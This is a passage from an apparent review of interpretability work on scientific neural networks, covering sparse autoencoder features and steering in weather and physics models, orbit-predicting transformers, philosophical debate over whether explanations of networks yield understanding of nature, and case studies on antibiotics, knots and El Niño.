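| Protein model: features per layer that match an annotation | up to 2,548 | 0 (shuffled model weights) |
| Language model: interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 (partly random dictionary) |
| Satellite embeddings: features that match at most one land group | 88% | 89% (fixed random dictionary) |
| Satellite embeddings: variance left unexplained | 2.7% | 22% (fixed random dictionary) |

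The satellite features looked specific because they were sparse. With 16 of 1,024 features active per pixel, an average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels, too few to match a broad class well. Most features matched no class. Training the dictionary improved the reconstruction but not this measure of specificity. The best-matching sparse features also detected classes less well than the best raw numbers, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.84 respectively, where 0.5 is chance.

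The cyclone feature's advantage over single neurons may also come partly from sparsity. A random feature seems unlikely to follow individual hurricanes across every ocean, but measuring the effect of sparsity would require a control with a fixed random dictionary for GraphCast.

An autoencoder can reproduce a model's activity accurately without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The top-k type recovered 43%. All four found almost exclusively the common directions, which matters for science because the interesting events are often rare.

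### Steering Walrus with known concepts

Researchers who already know which concept they want can skip the autoencoder. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, ran Walrus on shear flows with vortices and on smooth ones, and averaged the activity of its last block over each group. The difference between the averages is a direction $\Delta$, and they steered the model by replacing its activity $a$ with roughly

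$$a + s\,\Delta ,$$

where $s$ sets the strength.

A negative $s$ smoothed away existing vortices. Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, so the negative $s$ might simply have suppressed that change and preserved the smooth starting state. That does not explain why a positive $s$ created vortices in a smooth flow. Directions for diffusion and simulation speed also worked.

The vortex direction also affected other systems. It strengthened rotation along shock fronts in a gas, and it turned drifting spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction with no fluid flow. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned a general concept of rotation. But spirals are also an ordinary pattern for this reaction in the training simulations, so the steering may instead have pushed the model towards a neighbouring pattern it had learned in training.

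These results depended on averaging the direction over space first. When the team kept the spatial layout, positive and negative steering both increased convection in a heated fluid, although a direction that controls rotation should have opposite effects when its sign is reversed. Smooth flows far from forming vortices needed such strong steering that the velocity and pressure fields became unphysical. The team judged realism by eye and left open whether Walrus simulates a valid disturbance or only makes the output look more like a vortex. The second possibility is harder to exclude for Walrus than for GraphCast, because Walrus was steered in its last block, just before the decoder that produces the output, rather than in a middle layer.

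Peng and colleagues report that, in language models, simple methods often beat sparse autoencoders at detecting or steering a concept the user can name. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for listing concepts nobody has specified. Vorticity is a known concept, so comparing averages suits it. An autoencoder would be more useful for a flow structure without a name, but no annotation would exist to check the feature against.

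### Correcting the timing of a flow surrogate

Autoencoder features can still help with a known problem if they isolate it better than the model's raw activations do. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) studied a surrogate model of flow past a cylinder, where vortices leave the two sides in turn. Such a model can predict the right vortices but gradually fall behind the real flow.

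They looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. Rotating such a pair by an angle $\varphi$ turns $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ into $(\cos(\theta+\varphi), \sin(\theta+\varphi))$, which moves the oscillation forward in time without changing its size. They fitted a slowly varying angle for each pair, without retraining the surrogate.

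The correction closed 26.1% of the gap to the target, measured in squared error. The same procedure closed 16.0% with principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, and 4.1% with the raw activity. Fixing features at constant values or scaling them made the forecast much worse, although scaling had worked for the hurricane. Scaling can change a storm's strength, which is an amplitude, but it can't correct a delay.

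The scaling result also suggests that the baseline was poorly tuned. Hu and colleagues optimised the scale factors, but scaling still more than doubled the error. A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, so the best factors should not have made it worse.

The gain is modest. The error fell from 1.15 to 0.99 times the target's root-mean-square velocity, and a forecast of zero everywhere would score 1. The target was the surrogate's own output shifted by eight frames, about a third of a cycle, so the experiment did not correct a real delay. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the settings on the same flow they used for the final scores. The advantage over principal components is consistent across settings, but they did not test a random dictionary.

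### One layer at a time

Most of these studies examine a single layer. The GraphCast autoencoder covers the points of the internal mesh but not the connections between them, which also carry information from layer to layer. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used one part of the twentieth of Walrus's 40 blocks. If Walrus represents rotation elsewhere, or spreads it over several layers, their features would look disordered even if the model handled rotation consistently.

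Analysing two layers does not by itself show how one produces the other. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) found a feature for European heatwaves in the last block of SONNY, a weather transformer. Its activity correlated at 0.90 with one feature in the first layer and at −0.90 with another, and Cheon describes the three as a circuit. But the correlations span 500 days, and features that only follow the seasons would also correlate over that period. Switching off the early features and checking whether the heatwave feature changes would test the claim.

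### Whether features add up

A standard autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal activity as a weighted sum of directions. Cheon objects that weather often has thresholds, so a heatwave pattern may not register until conditions pass a certain point. Cheon's autoencoder, KAN-SAE, therefore learns a separate response curve for every feature. This changes only the encoder, and the decoder still adds the features together.

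KAN-SAE used 975 of its 1,024 possible features, compared with 566 in a standard version, but it explained slightly less variance (84.2% against 86.6%). The two counts are not fully comparable, because Cheon judged KAN-SAE's features by the size of their learned curves, not by whether they were ever active. The standard version also lacked the top-k rule and the extra training term that MacMillan and Ouellette used to revive unused features.

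For the June 2019 European heatwave, KAN-SAE's feature peaked 2° from the event's centre, while the closest standard feature peaked 51° away, over the Middle East. For a Pacific typhoon, both versions had a feature within 3° of the storm.

Adding the heatwave direction to SONNY's activity warmed its 24-hour forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 °C on average, and the warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. That supports the additive picture for this one feature, at least in the last block and over this range. GraphCast's runaway hurricane shows that proportionality can fail when the change is large. Neither experiment tests how features combine. To test that, researchers would have to add two directions at once, such as those for a heatwave and a neighbouring storm, and compare the resulting change in the forecast with the sum of the changes each direction causes alone.

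## From explaining a model to a claim about nature

When researchers turned up GraphCast's cyclone feature, the forecast hurricane grew stronger. This is good evidence about how GraphCast represents cyclones, but meteorologists want to know how the atmosphere produces them. To use this result as evidence about the atmosphere, they need a reason to think GraphCast and the atmosphere work in similar ways.

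### Same outputs, different workings

Oh and Jin argue that this reason cannot come from testing the model's reliability and the explanation's faithfulness. The scientist wants to know the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causes, its mechanisms and what would happen if something were different. Neither test uses information about that structure, so neither can distinguish a model that works as the phenomenon does from one that reaches the same outputs in another way.

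For example, suppose someone builds a pile by adding one stone on the first day, two on the second, three on the third, and so on for $n$ days. One model finds the total by adding up the stones placed each day, which is how the pile grows. Another computes $n(n+1)/2$. Both give the correct total for every $n$, so both are reliable. But a perfectly faithful explanation of the second model describes a multiplication and a halving, neither of which happened to the pile.

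Oh and Jin also discuss a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half of their performance at new hospitals. Heatmaps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the small markers that distinguish left from right. The researchers checked this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. The heatmaps correctly showed what the networks used, but recognizing that the markers were not signs of disease required knowledge of X-rays.

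Testing at new hospitals does not always expose such a fault. In the same study, patients' posture during the X-ray was related to the diagnosis in both datasets. If that holds wherever researchers can collect images, a network that relies on posture will pass every test. Testing on a ward that positions all its patients alike could expose the fault, but researchers would look for such a ward only if they already suspected posture.

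Another approach is to build known structure into the network, so that it can represent only mechanisms of the right kind. A faithful explanation of the network then also describes the phenomenon, but Oh and Jin point out that the scientist supplied the built-in part of that description by choosing the architecture. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) discusses a network that Lemos and colleagues trained on observed orbits in the solar system. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. However, they had built the network as a graph whose connections stood for forces between bodies, and they had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", though he considers it a significant achievement because so many bodies act on each other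 at once.

Oh and Jin's argument also applies to scientific theories, since several theories can always fit the same observations. Scientists still choose between them, partly by preferring theories that are simple and work in many settings. The equations in a weather simulator also describe many other fluids, whereas a weather network predicts only weather. Beisbart has no objection in principle to inferring that a network has captured the relevant laws or causes if it succeeds across an extremely broad range of cases. He thinks the range of present networks is too narrow to support that inference.

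Oh and Jin distinguish a strong and a weak reading of an explanation. On the strong reading, the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works, and they argue that reliability and faithfulness cannot establish this. On the weak reading, it shows how the phenomenon could work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to investigate. Even the weak reading needs outside support, such as established theory, evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or a possible test on the phenomenon itself. Without any of these, scientists would have no more reason to link a disease to a cloudy patch in the lung than to a marker at the edge of the X-ray.

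### Orbits predicted without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test of whether accurate prediction leads a network to the right structure, because physicists know that structure. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Newton later explained the ellipses with gravity, a force that also applies to many other things.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The planets moved around their sun under Newton's laws but did not attract each other. The transformer received the positions as a sequence, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and learned to predict the next position. On held-out solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

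The team then tested whether the transformer had learned the physics as well. A model that relies on masses, relative positions and relative velocities should generalise sensibly when it learns a new quantity that depends on them. The team created 100 small datasets, each with a different linear function of these variables as the target, and trained the transformer further on them. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different physical states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

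They also trained it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces as training examples, and the other predictions were poor. They then trained the transformer on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied it to five new samples, which they called galaxies. For each sample, they used symbolic regression to find a formula for the predicted forces.

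| Sample | Formula that fitted the transformer's forces | Contains the distance $r$? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ | yes |
| Galaxy 1 | $\big(\sin\big(\tfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\big)+1.45\big)\cdot\tfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ | yes |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | no |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | no |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | yes |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | no |

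For comparison, the team trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that model in all five samples.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which saw only the positions, while the comparison model received the masses. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its own mass, so that mass cancels and hardly affects the orbit. Someone who knew Newton's law but had the same data as the transformer would have to guess the planet's mass and would often get the size of the force wrong. But they would still have found that the force weakens with distance, and wouldn't have needed a different law for each sample.

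In the team's experiments with the board game Othello, models seemed instead to learn only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move. After training the models on that task, the team trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to the transformer's design. Rounding the coordinates had given neighbouring positions unrelated codes, and the transformer had only partly learned which codes stood for nearby positions. They trained new transformers on exact coordinates and added noise to the inputs to teach the transformers to cope with their own errors. They then varied the number of past positions each transformer received, and looked for physical quantities with a linear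 probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity.

With two past positions, the probe recovered the gravitational force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With 100 past positions, the figures were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The transformer with 100 positions also predicted the orbits more accurately because, according to Liu and colleagues, fitting a whole ellipse is more robust to noise.

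A scientist who chose the most accurate transformer would therefore get the one that fits ellipses, and a faithful explanation of it would leave out gravity. That explanation would be true of planets, which move in ellipses, but little help in predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine. The researchers also relied on prior knowledge of physics to get the transformer that encoded the force. They tried a context of two because Newton's equations need only the present and previous positions, and they found the force because they were looking for it.

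### What understanding requires

Philosophers disagree about how much scientists need to know about a network before they can use it to understand the world. Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe her main example, Schelling's model of residential segregation, which works like the one in the surrogate study by Saves and colleagues. It doesn't matter how a programmer implements the model, as long as researchers have evidence about how real people choose their homes.

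Juan Durán's reliabilism offers a related defence of opaque models. It holds that a good record of correct results can justify believing a method's next result. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. A forecaster can reasonably trust a network's storm warning without knowing how the network produced it, but the network's record does not justify a claim about what caused the storm.

Räz and Beisbart reply to Sullivan that her claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. Boge and Mosig illustrate the difference between weaker and stronger understanding with AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein shapes from amino acid sequences. Biologists can use its predictions to better understand the range of protein shapes, but the network does not provide a mechanism that explains why proteins fold as they do.

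According to Beisbart's 2025 paper, a scientist needs an explanation to understand why something happened. An explanation is an argument that, for example, contains a law of nature or describes a mechanism. The explanation has to be correct in its main points, and the scientist has to accept it for good reasons and be able to use it, for instance to work out what would have happened under slightly different conditions.

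Scientists who have only trained and run a network usually fail the first condition, because they do not know whether it contains an explanation. Reducing link uncertainty does not solve this, because even strong evidence that a network tracks the correlations in a system does not show that it contains a law or mechanism. Beisbart contrasts such networks with conventional weather simulations. These may also be too complicated to follow in detail, but their programmers know that they contain the equations of fluid flow.

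Much of this dispute is about what counts as understanding. Sullivan mainly defends the claim that networks can show how a phenomenon might work, and her critics mainly object that this falls short of showing how it does work. The difference matters when conditions change. Boge and Mosig give scurvy as an example. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration. The remedy then failed repeatedly for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. These failures remained unexplained until scientists identified vitamin C. A network that had learned "lemons cure scurvy" from Lind's sailors would have made reliable predictions for them but wrong ones for sailors given boiled juice.

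Eamon Duede relies on the distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. An opaque network can suggest a hypothesis that scientists then test without using the network. If the test succeeds, it does not matter whether anyone understood the network, or even whether the explanation described it correctly. Faithfulness still matters in practice, because researchers who follow unfaithful explanations will waste more experiments. Boge and Mosig accordingly hold that scientists should make explanations obtained from networks testable, like any other scientific explanation.

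### Claims about the data

Some claims about the world are about statistical patterns rather than mechanisms. For example, a materials scientist may first want to know how strong powders with small crystals usually are. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) describes when analysing a model can answer such a question.

Their argument starts from what a network learns when its training minimises the squared error. The best possible predictor in that case is the average outcome for each input, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, which is a property of the data and not of any particular network. A network that comes close to this predictor can therefore stand in for it. If $X_S$ is the input of interest, such as crystal size, averaging the network's predictions over realistic inputs with $X_S = s$ gives

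$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(X) \mid X_S = s\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \mid X_S = s\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = s].$$

The right-hand side is the average strength of powders with crystals of size $s$. The result can be off because the network may differ from the best predictor and because the average covers only a limited number of examples. Researchers can estimate both errors, partly by retraining the network on different samples, and so attach an uncertainty to the curve.

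This approach requires averaging over inputs that occur together. An ordinary partial dependence plot can give a different curve when inputs are linked, because it combines each value of $X_S$ with every set of other inputs in the dataset, even when that combination never occurs. For a suppressor variable such as the boxed thermometer, the conditional average gives a flat curve, which is what a scientist would want.

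The curve still describes only an association. Applied to the X-ray data, it would correctly show that certain postures go with the disease, but a doctor could not cure anyone by changing their posture. To make a causal claim, scientists also need to know about what they have left out. Beisbart discusses a study by Knüsel and Baumberger in which a random forest predicted global temperature from natural and human influences on the climate. The model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human influences. This is evidence that people caused at least part of the warming, if the model tracks the relationship correctly and no omitted cause changed along with the human influences. Even then, the result identifies one cause but not the mechanism, which climate scientists already knew from physics.

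### When the model and the scientist disagree

Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, argues for using explanations to find new hypotheses. He uses the term "machine view" for the data that a network relied on. If the machine view agrees with what experts know, they gain confidence in the network. If it disagrees, and the network predicts better than existing methods, the disagreement may point to something the experts have missed. He notes that professional Go players improved after studying the unfamiliar moves of the program AlphaGo.

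Mengaldo requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to specialists. He also assumes that the network is causal and has learned something useful about the phenomenon. Most of his argument depends on this assumption. If the network has captured real causes and the heatmap is accurate, a surprising heatmap reveals something about nature. But Oh and Jin argue that scientists cannot establish this from the network and the heatmap. Mengaldo also warns that the patterns may be spurious and lead scientists to look for reasons that do not exist.

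His example is a transformer that predicts heatwaves in the Indochina Peninsula. ChatGPT interpreted the model's heatmaps to mean that it relied mainly on rising temperatures over the last two days, and to a lesser extent on high pressure and water vapour. This agrees with what meteorologists already knew, so the example shows how an expert could check a network but not how one could make a discovery.

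A referee of *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* objected that comparing explanations with existing knowledge has a third possible result besides "nothing new" and "new knowledge", namely false knowledge. The referee also pointed out that experts who interpret a heatmap cannot find out why the network used certain data and can only say why they think it did. If a finding must connect with existing knowledge to count as understandable, it is unclear how scientists would recognise a true discovery that lacks such a connection.

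Both Mengaldo and the referee refer to Messeri and Crockett, who warned in 2024 that scientists who use AI may believe they understand more than they do. They describe three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists overestimate how well they understand a phenomenon. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they overlook that AI tools reflect particular data and choices. Mengaldo hopes that explanations will reduce these risks, but the referee thinks explanations could increase them. For example, a geologist who receives a plausible heatmap may see no reason to investigate further.

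Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, take the most optimistic view, arguing that explanation methods combined with causal reasoning can extract causal mechanisms from large models. They also warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. In one of their examples, researchers used Shapley-type scores to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a controller with rewards based on them, which reduced drag effectively. This is better evidence than a heatmap alone, because changing the flow had the intended effect. However, such scores do not measure causal influence, so the controller's success shows that the structures are useful targets, but not that the scores rank the causes of drag correctly.

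### A class of antibiotics

In *Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics with Explainable Deep Learning* (2024), Wong and colleagues used explanations to look for new drugs. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for their effect on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They trained graph neural networks on the results and used the networks to predict these properties for about 12 million other compounds.

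For compounds with high predicted antibiotic activity and low predicted toxicity, an algorithm searched for a small part of each molecule that accounted for the prediction. The team used these parts, called rationales, to group promising compounds into possible structural classes. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes derived from rationales. One class worked against drug-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

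The networks' predictions narrowed 12 million compounds to a number that a laboratory could test. The explanations grouped compounds by shared structure, which is valuable because chemists can vary that structure and study a whole family instead of a single molecule. Laboratory tests were still needed to show that the compounds killed bacteria, and mouse experiments to show that they worked in a living animal. A rationale identifies only the part of a molecule that the network associated with activity, so finding out how the compounds kill bacteria also required separate experiments.

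The rationales were pieces of molecules, which chemists already use and can look up, buy or modify. This made the explanation easy to test, unlike a heatmap over the pixels of a micrograph.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a proof can settle whether a pattern suggested by a network is real. In *Advancing Mathematics by Guiding Human Intuition with AI*, Davies and colleagues (2021) looked for a connection between two ways of describing a knot. One is algebraic and includes a whole number called the signature, written $\sigma(K)$ for a knot $K$. The other describes the geometry of the space around the knot, including the volume of that space.

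They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities. It did much better than chance, which suggested that a connection existed. They then used the gradient to see which quantities mattered most, and three stood out. All three describe the geometry near the knot itself. The mathematicians combined them into a single new quantity, which they called the natural slope, and conjectured that twice the signature is close to it:

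$$\big|\,2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)\,\big| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(K)$ is the volume and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Large collections of knots agreed with the conjecture, but it was false. The team constructed counterexamples, and then proved a corrected version:

$$\big|\,2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)\,\big| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3},$$

where $\mathrm{inj}(K)$ is the injectivity radius, another geometric measure.

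The explanation reduced a long list of candidates to three. People then devised the slope, guessed the inequality, found out why it failed and proved the corrected statement. The first conjecture is a useful warning for other sciences, because it had passed the kind of test that scientists normally rely on. Mathematicians could construct knots that violated it, but a scientist whose finding holds in every available dataset often has no way to construct a case that would refute it.

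This example also shows why a sensitivity can be enough for discovery. The mathematicians used the gradient only to decide which inputs to study, and their proof did not depend on it, so the gradient did not have to divide the predicted signature correctly among the inputs.

### Producing an El Niño in a simulator

Geoscientists can rarely experiment on the system they study, so they often test an explanation on a simulator. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) did this in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, using the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified simulator of the tropical Pacific and the air above it. They simulated 12,000 years of climate and trained networks to predict sea temperature in the eastern Pacific. With 10,000 years of training data, the networks explained more than 95% of the variance ten months ahead.

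The team wanted an explanation that they could add to the ocean as a pattern, and existing attributions are not suited to this. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ at the point $(1, -1)$, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives each input a score of 1. These scores are correct as a division of the prediction, but raising both inputs by the same amount changes nothing. Hui and colleagues therefore combine the gradients $\nabla f(z_j)$ at all $n$ training states into a matrix and apply its square root to the current state's departure from the average, $x - \mu$:

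$$M = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(z_j)\,\nabla f(z_j)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad e(x) = \frac{M^{1/2}(x-\mu)}{\lVert M^{1/2}(x-\mu)\rVert}.$$

The matrix is large along patterns that usually affect the predictions strongly. The explanation $e(x)$ therefore keeps the parts of the current state that follow those patterns and shrinks the rest. In the small example, it gives a pattern proportional to $(1, -1)$, which does change the prediction.

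Ten months before an extreme El Niño, the explanation showed a deeper layer of warm water along the equator. This agrees with recharge theory, developed by 1997, which holds that heat builds up below the surface before an El Niño. The explanation also showed a shallower warm layer in the south-eastern Pacific, which the simplest version of the theory does not predict. Both features usually appeared in the simulator before strong events, and the south-eastern one preceded each of the 20 strongest warm events in the test data.

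The explanation for a strong La Niña, the cold counterpart, was almost exactly the reverse. The formula gives opposite explanations for opposite states, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems. More than half of the El Niño explanation's weight was on ocean currents, whose pattern only loosely matched the typical currents before strong events (similarity 0.33). Hui and colleagues therefore interpret the currents in the explanation as sensitivities of the network.

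The team then used the explanation to alter the simulator's ocean. Pushing the ocean along the El Niño pattern from nearly neutral conditions generally produced a strong event ten months later, and pushing it the opposite way could prevent an event. Because the network had learned only from the simulator's output, the experiment directly tested whether the explanation applied to the system that produced the data.

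Here the explanation identified a specific pattern, including the unexpected south-eastern part. The simulator runs showed that the whole pattern affects El Niño in the Zebiak–Cane model, but they did not separate the effect of the south-eastern part from the rest. Recharge theory, which came from decades of earlier research, explains why the equatorial part works. Hui and colleagues treat the south-eastern part as a hypothesis that may be specific to their simulator.

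Another El Niño study, *Tropical basin interactions reduce spring predictability barrier of ENSO*, ran its experiments inside the network. It found that information from the Indian and Atlantic Oceans improves a network's forecasts, but acknowledges that this shows only statistical importance. To look for a physical cause, the researchers held one ocean's surface temperature at its observed values, set all variables in the other to zero, and let the network simulate 1980 to 2023. Oceanographers run similar experiments with physical models.

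These experiments can show how the network carries an influence from one ocean to another. But the Lorenz-63 and convection networks forecast accurately yet responded wrongly to some small changes, so a network's response to an altered ocean is weak evidence about the real ocean. Setting a whole basin to zero may also take the network outside its training data. The researchers could run the same experiment in a physical climate model. If the model and the network gave the same response, the claim about the Pacific would no longer depend on the network alone. Hui and colleagues' pattern needs a similar check in more detailed ocean models and in measurements of the south-eastern Pacific.
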